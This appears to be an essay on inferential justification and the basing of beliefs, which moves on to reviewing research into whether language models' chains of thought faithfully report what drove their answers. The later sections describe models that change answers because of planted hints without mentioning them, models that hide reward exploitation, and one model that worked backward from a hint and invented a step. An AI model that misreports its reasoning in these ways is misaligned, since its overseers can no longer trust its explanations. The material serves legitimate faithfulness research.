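De Toffoli thinks her view extends beyond mathematics, but it is unlikely to help Ana in the seeming version. Ana's reasoning there is more like Mr. Absent's than Kempe's, because a competent mathematician would want a proof of her rule and could refute it almost immediately. In the textbook version, Ana uses a result from a reputable source without proving it herself, as mathematicians often do.

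### Inferential appearances

Michael Huemer's view is more favorable to Ana. His phenomenal conservatism holds that a person has at least some justification for believing what seems true to her if she has no defeaters. He extends this to inferential appearances, or seemings, in which a conclusion seems true or probable in light of a premise. Chudnoff locates inferential seemings in the felt difference between following an argument and merely keeping up with it. Someone who merely keeps up accepts each claim without seeing how the conclusion follows.

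Moretti, in *Inferential seemings and the problem of reflective awareness*, sets out Huemer's conditions. A person's belief that P is justified by inference from E if and only if:

- She is justified in believing E.
- P seems to her to be true or probable in light of E.
- Her justification for E doesn't depend on her justification for P.
- She has no defeater for P.
- Her belief that E causes her belief that P through this appearance, in a normal way.

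The theory doesn't require E to support P, unlike the condition that Huemer proposed in place of Fumerton's principle. In defense of the theory, he describes a skilled mathematician who has carefully worked through an apparent proof without noticing that she made a subtle mistake. He argues that it would be irrational for her not to believe her conclusion, and that she is therefore justified in believing it.

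Ana meets all five conditions in the seeming version, at least until someone mentions 6. But Mr. Absent would meet them too if his argument seemed good to him and he had no reason to distrust himself. Even Lacy could meet them if it seemed to him that his two premises guaranteed whatever he wanted to conclude. De Toffoli objects that Huemer makes mathematical justification too easy to get, and these cases support her objection.

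Moretti finds Huemer's theory plausible for people who don't reflect on how things appear to them, but he thinks it has a problem with people who do. Suppose Ana notices that her conclusion seems to follow and wonders why. It may seem to follow because it does, or because she is tired or has mixed up her rule with a similar one that is correct. Moretti argues that once she has thought of these explanations, it would be arbitrary to accept the first unless she has a reason, other than the appearance itself, to reject the others. She loses her justification if she has no such reason, and if she has one, her justification now depends on it as well as on her belief in her friend's report.

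Moretti is mainly concerned with skeptical arguments, in which the alternative explanation might be an undetectable demon. He suggests that Huemer's supporters could answer them by adding a theory on which people are entitled to trust some things without evidence. He thinks ordinary possibilities of error are easier to rule out, because people usually have evidence against them. Ana may know that she isn't tired and that she is usually right about arithmetic. But then this evidence helps to justify her conclusion, as the textbook does in the other version. If she has no such evidence, the sensible response to her doubts is to test the rule on a few numbers, and she would soon find that it is false.

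### Sound and unsound appearances

In *Appearances, Rationality, and Justified Belief*, Jackson (2011) agrees with Huemer that it can be irrational to resist the conclusion of a fallacious inference, but denies that this makes the conclusion justified. He argues that anyone who infers a conclusion fallaciously believes it for a bad reason, and that nobody is justified in believing something only for a bad reason. If we deny the first claim, he says, we have to accept that a reason is good whenever someone takes it to be good, and then nobody who tried to follow the evidence could fail.

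To support the second claim, Jackson compares beliefs with actions. Chloe punches a stranger in a pub because he looked at her pint in a funny way. She thinks this is a good reason, but it obviously isn't, and her action isn't justified.

Chloe may not be the best comparison for every version of Ana. Jackson also mentions Andrew, who has ordered chicken in a restaurant without knowing that it is contaminated with salmonella. Jackson accepts that Andrew should eat the chicken in one sense and shouldn't in another. Andrew has made a reasonable mistake about his food, whereas Chloe is wrong about what counts as a reason. Ana's mistake is like Chloe's in that she is wrong about what her premise is a reason for. But in the textbook version, she trusts a good publisher just as Andrew trusts a restaurant. If people can have misleading evidence about what follows from what, it isn't obvious that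 Ana should count as unjustified because Chloe does. In the seeming version, Ana has nothing comparable to the restaurant, so the comparison with Chloe is more convincing.

Jackson explains how a belief can be unjustified even though it would be irrational to resist it. An appearance normally leads directly to a belief, but people can block the belief. For example, the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal but are the same length, and people who know about the illusion don't believe the lines are unequal. On Jackson's theory, a belief is justified if and only if the person is justified in not blocking it and it comes from a *sound* appearance. An appearance is unsound if something has already gone wrong by the time the person has it, as when she has reasoned fallaciously or started from an unjustified belief.

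Two of his examples show that each requirement matters. Janet has had full marks on all her math homework this semester, so she trusts her next piece of reasoning, but she makes a mistake. She was right not to block her conclusion, but it is unjustified because the appearance is unsound. Belinda has had terrible marks and recklessly trusts her reasoning, which this time is perfect. The appearance is sound, but she should have blocked it, so her belief isn't justified either.

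If Ana is usually good at arithmetic, she is in Janet's position in the seeming version. On Jackson's theory, because her conclusion appears to follow, rationality requires her to believe it, even though she isn't justified in believing it. This sounds odd, but he argues that one mistake commonly leads to another in this way. For example, Heather falsely believes that she should torture a kitten right now. Given this belief, she would be irrational not to do it, but she wouldn't be justified in doing it.

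Jackson considers an objection that Huemer suggested to him. Ana's evidence leaves the question open, so she is justified in not believing her conclusion. But as long as the conclusion seems to follow, she can avoid believing it only by blocking it. So it seems that she is justified in blocking it, which Jackson denies.

Jackson replies with the example of Derek, who has drunk too much to drive home from a bar and needs $20 for a taxi. A friend would lend it to him, but he refuses to borrow from friends, so he can get the money only by mugging someone. Derek should get the $20, but he isn't justified in mugging anyone, because his own mistake has ruled out the proper way of getting it. Jackson thinks that people who reason fallaciously have similarly ruled out the proper way of suspending judgment.

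The reply works better for Ana than for Kempe. Derek can change his mind about borrowing. Ana can't decide that her conclusion will no longer seem to follow, but she can try 6 and find her mistake. Kempe's mistake was much harder to find. Before Heawood found it, Kempe would have been wrong to block his conclusion, but on Jackson's theory he was also unjustified in believing it. So he may have had no justified attitude available. Jackson accepts that this can happen.

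### Conditional reliability

Reliabilists judge a way of reasoning by how well it works. They usually require *conditional reliability*, which means that the conclusions are mostly true when the premises are true. They can't require the conclusions to be mostly true overall, because good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. Valid inferences have perfect conditional reliability, and good inductive inferences have enough. Ana's rule isn't reliable enough, since it works only half the time.

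Båve, in *Validity as Truth-Conduciveness*, suggests a stricter standard, on which a good deductive rule needs only to preserve truth in almost all of its instances. He allows exceptions because the intuitive rules that let us infer "it is true that snow is white" from "snow is white", and vice versa, lead to contradictions about sentences like "this sentence is not true" when combined with the rules of classical logic. He thinks that people can be entitled to use a rule that meets this standard unless they have a defeater.

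Rules like Ana's show why it matters which instances we count. Consider the rule that if the square of a whole number is divisible by 10,201 (101 × 101), then so is the number itself. The rule fails only for multiples of 101 that aren't multiples of 10,201. Fewer than 1 in 100 whole numbers are like this, so the rule preserves truth for more than 99% of them. But when its premise is true, its conclusion is true only 1 time in 101. The rule rarely leads from a truth to a falsehood because its premise is rarely true. Båve doesn't have to say that anyone may rationally use this rule, since he ties his standard to rationality only for basic rules of deduction. But for other rules, conditional reliability is clearly a better test.

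In *On What Inferentially Justifies What*, Tucker argues that even conditional reliability is too easy to achieve. He considers the view that one claim supports another if, in the possible situations most similar to the actual one, the second is usually true when the first is. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is a necessary truth, so it is true in every situation where Tucker's students hate a particular beer. The view therefore implies that their hating the beer supports the theorem. Juan Comesaña suggests that reliabilists can make this less troubling by considering an ideally rational person, who would be certain of every necessary truth anyway. Tucker answers that even this person wouldn't believe the theorem *because* the students hate the beer.

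The problem also arises for contingent truths. Fred knows that if he intends to start a fire, there will be one in his office in the next ten minutes. He also knows that he doesn't intend to start one, so he concludes that there won't be a fire. His inference commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent, and it's invalid because a fire could start in some other way. But Fred's office is an ordinary one with safe wiring, so his conclusion is nearly always true when his premises are. Tucker thinks that Fred's premises don't support his conclusion. They would if they included the claim that a fire is unlikely unless he intends to start one, but he hasn't used that claim.

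A reliabilist can reply that we should evaluate Fred's general way of reasoning rather than this one argument. Denying the antecedent often leads people from truths to falsehoods when their conclusions are less safe than Fred's. This reply is reasonable, but it brings back the problem of how broadly to describe a process. In the seeming version, Ana could be applying the rule for 12 or relying on whatever rules of arithmetic seem obvious to her, and the second process might work nearly all the time if she is good at arithmetic.

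### Justified, rational and blameless

People who think Ana is justified in the seeming version may be mistaking something else that is true of her for justification. If she is blameless, she doesn't deserve criticism for believing her conclusion. If believing it is rational in Jackson's limited sense, she would be wrong to block the belief, given how things appear to her and what else she believes. If her belief is justified, on the usual view, she holds it for a good enough reason.

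Someone can be blameless without being justified, as Ms. Acid is. People can also be justified in what they come to believe even if they deserve criticism for thinking about it. In Jackson's example, he counts the books on a shelf when he should be trying to get to sleep, but he can still learn how many there are.

Blame also depends on factors unrelated to how well someone's premises support her conclusion. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* allows that Suzy deserves some reproach for not checking whether "billion" meant the same thing in both countries, but would deserve none if the difference were subtle enough. Her reasoning would be invalid either way. The stakes can matter too. Nobody would blame Ana much for not testing her rule before a raffle, but we would blame her a great deal if she were using it to calculate drug doses, even though the rule would be just as obvious to her and as unreliable.

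Rationality is harder to separate from justification, partly because philosophers use the words differently. Wedgwood uses "justified" and "rational" for the same concept, but he needn't disagree with Jackson about Janet. Wedgwood is mostly concerned with what someone would believe if she thought in a perfectly rational way, and Janet's slip falls short of that. Jackson agrees that we wouldn't normally call a belief rational if someone reached it by a fallacy, and means only that Janet would have been wrong to block her belief.

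Huemer and Jackson disagree about more than words. Both think that Ana would be irrational to resist her conclusion while it seems to follow, but Huemer infers from this that she is justified in believing it. Heather's case shows that this inference doesn't always hold, since what is rational for someone can depend on a mistake she has already made. Huemer could answer that Heather's mistake is an unjustified belief, whereas Ana was only misled by an appearance, and we don't call people unjustified for trusting an illusion they have no reason to suspect.

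But when one claim appears to Ana to follow from another, that appearance is not much like an illusion, because it results from her own reasoning, which is what we are evaluating. Without evidence that she is good at recognizing such rules, she has only her friend's report, which is too weak to justify her conclusion. So her belief may be rational, in Jackson's sense, and she may be blameless, but she doesn't seem to be justified. This objection doesn't apply to the textbook version, where she has a reason to trust the rule that doesn't depend on how obvious it seems to her.

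## Whether stated reasons include what moved the answer, in people and in models

In the lucky-number version, Ana cites an inference that played no part in convincing her, so we can learn little about her belief from the quality of that inference. Even if it were valid, her belief would still rest only on her lucky number.

A bad stated inference can also make a justified belief look unjustified. Suppose Ana sees the number 24 on her ticket and concludes that it is divisible by 12. When someone asks how she knows, she shows off by arguing from its square instead. Her argument is invalid, but her belief is justified because it rests on what she saw. Before we judge a belief by the inference someone states, we need to know whether the belief rests on that inference.

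### Declaring a reason

Gilbert Harman held that a person's reasons are the considerations that figure in the correct psychological explanation of her belief. He thought much of this reasoning is unconscious. If so, a person who states her reasons reports, at best, the part of the explanation she has noticed.

*On Justifying and Being Justified* (Leite 2004) argues that this view misunderstands what people do when they give reasons. Leite calls it the Spectatorial Conception, because it treats the basis of a belief as something the person discovers rather than something she helps to settle. When we ask someone why she thinks something is true, she usually thinks about the subject, not her own psychology. If she answered that, to the best of her knowledge, her reasons were such and such, we would tell her to make up her mind. And if she were only offering a hypothesis about herself, she could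 answer any criticism of those reasons by saying that they might not be her real ones, so her belief might be justified anyway.

Leite adds that the Spectatorial Conception treats an incoherent remark as coherent: "My belief is based on this, but I don't base it on this, because it's a terrible reason." This argument is less convincing, because people do say things like "I only believe that because my father always said it, and he was no expert." The remark is strange if the speaker intends to keep the belief, but a causal theorist can explain this by saying that she ought to give it up.

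On Leite's own account, a person believes something for a reason when two conditions hold. She accepts the reason as good enough, which commits her to reconsidering her belief if the reason turns out to be inadequate. This commitment must also help explain, in ordinary psychological terms, what she thinks and does. She can take on the commitment just by forming the belief, as when she sees footprints in the snow and concludes that someone has been there. She can also take it on later, by sincerely declaring her reason. For example, Leite believes that he lives in the United States and knows many things that support this, but he doubts that he currently believes it because of any particular one of them. If someone challenged him and he settled on one, it could become his reason.

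But people who rationalize may offer reasons sincerely, and even rely on them when thinking alone. Leite denies that they believe for those reasons, because the reasons don't explain why they believe. The reasons lucky-number Ana gives don't seem to explain her belief either, so Leite and the causal theorists agree about her.

They may disagree about how common such people are. Leite treats rationalization as exceptional and thinks that when people are functioning rationally, the reasons they consciously adopt explain their beliefs. This is partly a psychological claim, which experiments can test.

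Leite's view also applies to textbook Ana, who does rely on the reasons she gives. He thinks an adult's belief is justified only if she can normally defend it with reasons that really support it and answer objections grounded in the facts. Ana couldn't answer the objection that her rule fails for 6, so by this standard her conclusion seems unjustified, however good her textbook is. But the standard may be too strict, since the physicist of the late 1700s couldn't have answered Einstein's objections to Newton either.

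### The debasing demon

In 2010, Jonathan Schaffer described a way people could be wrong about the basis of every belief they have. His "debasing demon" makes a person form a belief by guessing or wishful thinking, and later gives her the impression that she formed it on good evidence. Descartes had imagined a demon that makes people's beliefs false, but that demon can't make someone believe falsely that she exists, because she has to exist to be deceived. Schaffer's demon can affect true beliefs too, so even a person's belief that she exists could have started as a guess.

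*The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, by Bondy and Carter, quotes the three claims on which Schaffer relies. In slightly simpler words, they are:

- Knowledge requires a belief that is properly based on the evidence.
- Any belief can have an improper basis.
- Whenever a belief has an improper basis, it can later seem to the person that she based it properly.

To conclude from these claims that nobody knows anything, a skeptic would also have to argue that we can't rule the demon out and that knowledge requires ruling it out. Conee accepts that a debasing demon is possible, but argues in *Debasing Skepticism Refuted* (2015) that this possibility doesn't strengthen any case for skepticism.

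Bondy and Carter argue that the demon case isn't possible on any leading theory of basing. Suppose the demon makes Ana believe her conclusion for a bad reason, and then makes her think she relied on her friend's report. If thinking a reason is good is enough for basing, her belief is now based on the report. If basing *requires* her to think the reason is good, her belief isn't based on the bad reason, because she no longer thinks it supports her conclusion. On a causal theory like Turri's, the bad reason isn't the basis either, because the demon's interference doesn't manifest any of her cognitive traits.

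Only the first of these answers removes the threat. The other two imply that Ana's belief isn't based on the bad reason, but they don't imply that it is based on the report. The demon only needs her belief not to be properly based on the evidence, and a belief with no basis meets that condition. The demon could also work through traits that Ana already has. In the lucky-number case, Ana is superstitious without anyone's interference, and she still cites the wrong reasons.

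Bondy and Carter suggest another way to defeat the demon: hold that sincerely declaring a reason makes it one's reason. They attribute to Leite the even stronger view that a belief is based on a reason if and only if the person sincerely declares that reason. But Leite explicitly denies this because of rationalization. On his account, the demon could succeed by ensuring that the reasons people declare never explain their beliefs.

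### Planting an influence

People are sometimes wrong about their reasons. To find out when, an experimenter can change something that ought not to matter, such as the order of the options, and confirm that this affects people's answers. She then checks whether the reasons they give mention the change.

Researchers use the same design with language models. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version that tests whether models defer too much to their users. The experimenter changes only the user's stated preference and measures how far the answers shift toward it.

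Experimenters can tell what moved a particular answer more easily when a model gave it than when a person did. They can ask a model the same question with and without the influence, and neither run affects the other. People remember the question, so experimenters usually have to compare groups of people or how often people choose different options. These comparisons can show that an influence changed some people's answers without showing whose.

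### Stockings and photographs

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), describes the classic experiment on people. Researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked passersby to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to prefer the pairs farther to the right. *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, a summary of the research, says that they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the experimenters suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

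Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They proposed that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them. Quality is a plausible reason for choosing stockings and position isn't, so people cite quality. On this theory, people explain a response correctly when its real cause happens to be plausible, not because they observed that cause.

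The experiment doesn't show that the reasons people gave had no effect. Suppose a shopper looked at the stockings from left to right and slightly favored whichever pair she had seen last. The last pair might then have seemed the best made, and she might have chosen it because of that. She would be right about why she chose it, even though it wasn't better made and she didn't know why it seemed so. If she denied that position mattered, she would be mistaken only about a more distant cause. A shopper who chose the left-most pair probably wasn't following a preference for the right, so she had no such influence to report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a broader criticism, that skeptical readings of the experiment misidentify what introspection is supposed to detect.

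Experiments on choice blindness avoid some of these problems. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the first in 2005. In it, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one in each pair. Sometimes the experimenters used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed one, they readily explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

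The swap came after the choice, so it isn't a planted influence in the usual sense. But it can show that a stated reason is wrong, not just incomplete. If the face someone chose had no earrings, earrings can't have been what attracted her to it. The experiment doesn't show how often people invent reasons when nobody has swapped the photographs. Someone who trusts that she is holding the face she chose may look at it for reminders of what she liked, and this would normally work well enough.

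Leite treats rationalization as exceptional. Both experiments make that harder to do, since the participants were ordinary people with no obvious reason to deceive themselves. But most people seldom need to explain a preference between identical stockings or similar faces. Ana may have gone through her inference consciously, in words, before anyone asked about it, so the experiments give us less reason to doubt what she says in the textbook version than what the shoppers say.

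### What makes a model's reasoning faithful

A language model's chain of thought can resemble Ana's explanation in either version. It might describe how the model reached its answer, or it might be a plausible argument for an answer the model reached some other way.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call stated reasoning faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They make three main demands:

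- The stated steps must be causally relevant. If we could replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- The conclusion must depend causally on the stated reasoning, and not on something else that the reasoning merely covers for.
- The reasoning must be complete, which means that it discloses every critical cause of the answer. It doesn't have to describe every computation inside the model.

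They also discuss whether the steps must be logically sound, but don't strictly require it, because a model's actual reasoning can be bad. The same is true of people. When textbook Ana cites the report and the rule to explain her conclusion, her explanation is faithful even though the rule is false. If lucky-number Ana gave the same explanation word for word, it would fail all three demands.

Barez and colleagues illustrate the demands with a simple geometry problem. The model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It calculates that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. If the prompt also contained the false statement that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, the model might write out the same steps, copy the wrong sum and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the sum came from. A reader would think it had made a mistake in addition.

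Stated reasoning can also be incomplete when nobody has planted anything. Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the 1.

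Many researchers rely on chains of thought being faithful, meaning that the written steps show what happens inside the model. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and it counted 217 as depending on this idea, including 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

### Hints in multiple-choice questions

Most tests of completeness use multiple-choice questions. In an early one, Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and they argued for the answers they chose even when those answers were wrong. These models are out of date, but later researchers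 have kept the basic method.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They added six kinds of hints to questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports two more of their findings. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

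Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available, including DeepSeek-R1 and several released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints. The questions came from two standard tests, one covering many academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influencing a model if the model changed its answer to the one the hint pointed to.

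The five text hints changed 10,276 answers. The sixth hint, which put the target answer first among the options, had little effect. Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. In the first, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor said", and a panel of three other models judged the cases where the program found none.

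| What the hint says | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
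| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor hint, probably because a model can mention a consideration without presenting it as a reason for its answer. A model might write that a professor favors C and that it will work the problem out itself, then arrive at C. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment. The single judge may not, because the written argument doesn't appear to depend on the professor. If the hint did change the answer, the judge's stricter standard comes closer to testing whether the stated reasons are complete, since the reasoning mentions the professor's view but gives it no role in reaching the answer.

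Overall, the single judge found acknowledgments in 69.7% of cases, and the phrase search and panel found them in 82.6%. By the single judge's count, the models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The ranking of the models is stable across the two methods only at the extremes, although Young describes it as stable without that qualification. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the phrase search and panel but seventh by the single judge, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranks ninth and third, respectively.

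DeepSeek-R1 is the only model that both studies tested, and its rate was 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that his judge accepted a wider range of acknowledgments. Whatever the explanation, these rates are not fixed properties of the models. Companies have since released much stronger models, and the same rates may not apply to them.

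Young's method of identifying influence also has a weakness. Each model answered each question only once without a hint, and the settings minimized randomness but couldn't eliminate it, so some answers may have changed by chance. Suppose 2% of the hinted answers would have switched to the target anyway. Each hint appeared 5,976 times, so that would be about 120 answers per hint, which is less than 4% of the changes credited to the stolen answer key but nearly a fifth of those credited to the earlier conversation. Even if the reasoning in all 120 cases didn't mention the earlier conversation, removing them would raise the rate of mentioning it only from 35.5% to about 44%, which would still be the lowest rate for any hint.

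Young suggests that training encourages models to flag rule-breaking, which would explain why they mention the grader and the stolen key more often. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This result fits Young's suggestion, but neither experiment tested it by varying the training.

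A reasoning model may also acknowledge a hint in its chain of thought but not in any short explanation it includes in its final answer. Using a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A final answer may leave out the hint just because it leaves out most of the reasoning, so these figures don't establish Young's claim that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn that there was a hint.

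### What an omission shows

If a hint changed the answer and the stated reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning is incomplete. The stated steps may still have helped to produce the answer.

In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, a model's stated reasons apparently left out what moved its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote out a calculation that ended in 4. By examining its inner workings, the researchers found that it had worked backward from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the calculation would give 4.

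A hint could also decide between options that the written steps leave open. Suppose a model's steps really do rule out A and D, and a hint then changes its answer from B to C. The model would have answered B without the hint, but it might have answered A or D if it hadn't worked through the steps. Leaving out the hint makes the explanation misleading, even though the steps it includes did affect the answer.

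Or the hint could change which considerations the model finds. This happens to people too. If a colleague tells a mathematician that a conjecture is true, she may look for a proof when she would otherwise have looked for a counterexample. If she finds a correct proof and believes the conjecture because of it, her justification doesn't depend on her colleague's remark. She can leave the remark out when she explains why she believes the conjecture, although a complete history of her belief would include it. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" to mean completeness as a causal account, and a justification can be complete without that.

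This excuse is weaker for the models in Young's experiment, because the hints pointed to wrong answers. No correct argument from true premises could have led to those answers, except on a few questions where the official answer was itself mistaken. The written reasoning must therefore have contained a false claim or a bad step, or have failed to support the answer. The hint may explain why the model went wrong there, which a reader would want to know.

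Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without explicitly mentioning a hint, and Barez and colleagues accept that tests like these can overstate how unfaithful models are. The tests can also understate unfaithfulness, because a model might mention every hint an experimenter plants and still leave out influences that nobody thought to test, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained its addition. A model might also mention a hint but misrepresent how much it mattered.

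None of these tests requires that models have beliefs, because an experimenter can tell from the question, the hint, the answers and the written reasoning that the hint changed an answer and that the reasoning left it out. The results therefore can't show that a model's answer is doxastically justified or unjustified, which would require the answer to express a belief. Leite's account would require even more, because on his view a reasoner must be able to commit herself to reconsidering a belief if her reason for it fails. It is unclear whether a language model can make such a commitment, but an experimenter can at least change one of its stated steps and see whether its answer changes.

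## Whether a model's stated steps produce its answer

Experimenters can run intervention tests on a model's stated steps because the model continues an edited text just as it would its own. Nobody can run such a test on Ana, because it would mean replacing the rule in her head while leaving the rest of her thinking unchanged.

### The first tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set out four tests that later researchers have adapted:

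- Cut the chain of thought short after each sentence and ask for the answer.
- Put a mistake into one sentence, delete everything after it, and let the model continue.
- Reword the beginning of the chain and let the model continue.
- Replace the whole chain with dots.

The first two tests check for steps that come too late to affect the answer. If a model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four probably made no difference. Rewording the steps tests whether the exact phrasing carries information that a human reader would miss. Replacing the steps with dots tests whether the model benefits just from having more text to process before it answers.

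The main model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Having the full chain instead of none changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Rewording made little difference to accuracy, and the dots didn't improve it, so the benefit of a chain seemed to come from its content. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the larger one.

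These models are long out of date, but one limitation still applies. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to know how the model reached its answers, so their tests could rule out particular ways for a chain of thought to be unfaithful but couldn't confirm that any chain was faithful.

The last line of a chain usually states the answer, so if someone edits that line and the model's answer changes, the model may simply have copied it. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginnings of chains for this reason. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports that keeping only the last line lowered the accuracy of two of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models by at most 2 percentage points, while removing it lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

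*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies a version of the dots test to chains that fail to mention a hint. It replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. A change shows only that something in the chain affected the answer. A chain can pass this test and still omit the hint's influence, so this test and one that checks whether the chain mentions the hint can give different results without contradicting each other.

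### Editing the ticket rule

Suppose an experimenter tells a model that the square of the number on a ticket is divisible by 12, and asks whether the number itself is. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". It writes that any whole number whose square is divisible by 12 is also divisible by 12, concludes that the ticket number is divisible by 12, and answers "yes". The right answer is "can't tell".

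The experimenter corrects the rule in the model's text, so that it says the number is divisible by 6. She deletes everything after the rule and lets the model continue. Three results are likely:

| What the model does | What this suggests | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It answers "can't tell" | The written rule helped to produce the "yes" | The correction gave the model new information, which would have changed its answer whatever the "yes" had depended on |
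| It answers "yes" without mentioning the rule | The answer didn't need the written rule | The model applied the same false rule again without writing it down |
| It rejects the correction, writes the false rule again and answers "yes" | The answer didn't need that particular sentence, but may well depend on the false rule | The model was going to answer "yes" anyway and restored the rule to fit |

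To try to distinguish between these explanations, she can delete the rule without replacing it. This gives the model no new information, so a switch to "can't tell" would be better evidence that the answer depended on the rule. She should also run each version many times, since a model's answers can vary for the same text.

Another improvement is to predict the new answer. She could ask for the largest number that is certain to divide the ticket number, and edit the rule to give 24. The model might give almost any answer if the edit merely confused it. If it answers 24, it has probably used the edited rule.

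### Changing a step inside the model

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, made predictions of this kind and changed the model's internal state as well as its text. Their questions required a model to look up a series of facts about made-up names. For example, the model might be told that Dax's teacher is Wug and Wug's neighbor is Blick, then asked for the neighbor of Dax's teacher. The questions required two to six such steps, and the model had to state each one.

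As a model reads or writes a word, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. To change a step, the researchers ran the model on a version of the question with one fact changed so that the step named someone else. They copied the activations from the place where the model stated that name. Then they ran the original question again and pasted the copied activations at the same step, without changing the words. They counted this as a success only if the model gave the answer that the other name would have led to.

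Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, answered 224 of 250 questions correctly in the required format. When the researchers pasted activations into one of its early layers, the model gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of 851 attempts. It did so only about 11% of the time when they pasted the same activations at a random place in the text. Editing the name in the text instead produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 attempts.

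Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text exaggerates how much answers depend on the stated steps. But pasting activations may understate that dependence. The names were made up, so the model could get its answers only from the facts in the question. Yet when the researchers pasted activations over one of those facts, the model gave the predicted answer only 83% of the time. Some of the gap between 76.9% and 88.2% may therefore be due to pasting that didn't work.

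The smaller Qwen3-1.7B succeeded 54.8% of the time with pasting and 67.6% with edited text. Its success rate with pasting fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79%. Both are small models answering artificial questions, so the percentages may not apply to larger models or ordinary problems. The results still show that stated steps sometimes produce the answer, and that the content of a step can be what matters.

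### Inserted errors and difficulty

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into a model's reasoning on questions from three benchmarks: grade-school math problems, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and reasoning tasks chosen for their difficulty. They started from questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, for example by altering a number or confidently asserting a wrong answer, deleted the rest, and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

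The table shows how often three models followed the error. The results come from 21,238 continuations for Google's Gemma, 7,791 for Meta's Llama, and 1,603 for a small reasoning model from DeepSeek.

| Model | Grade-school math | Academic subjects | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

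Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on the benchmarks they found harder. Even within the academic subjects, where every question had the same format, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Similarly, Lanham and colleagues found that their model's answers depended most on the chain for algebra problems, which it rarely solved without one. DeepSeek's model followed fewer errors and didn't show the same pattern, perhaps because it learned to check its work in training.

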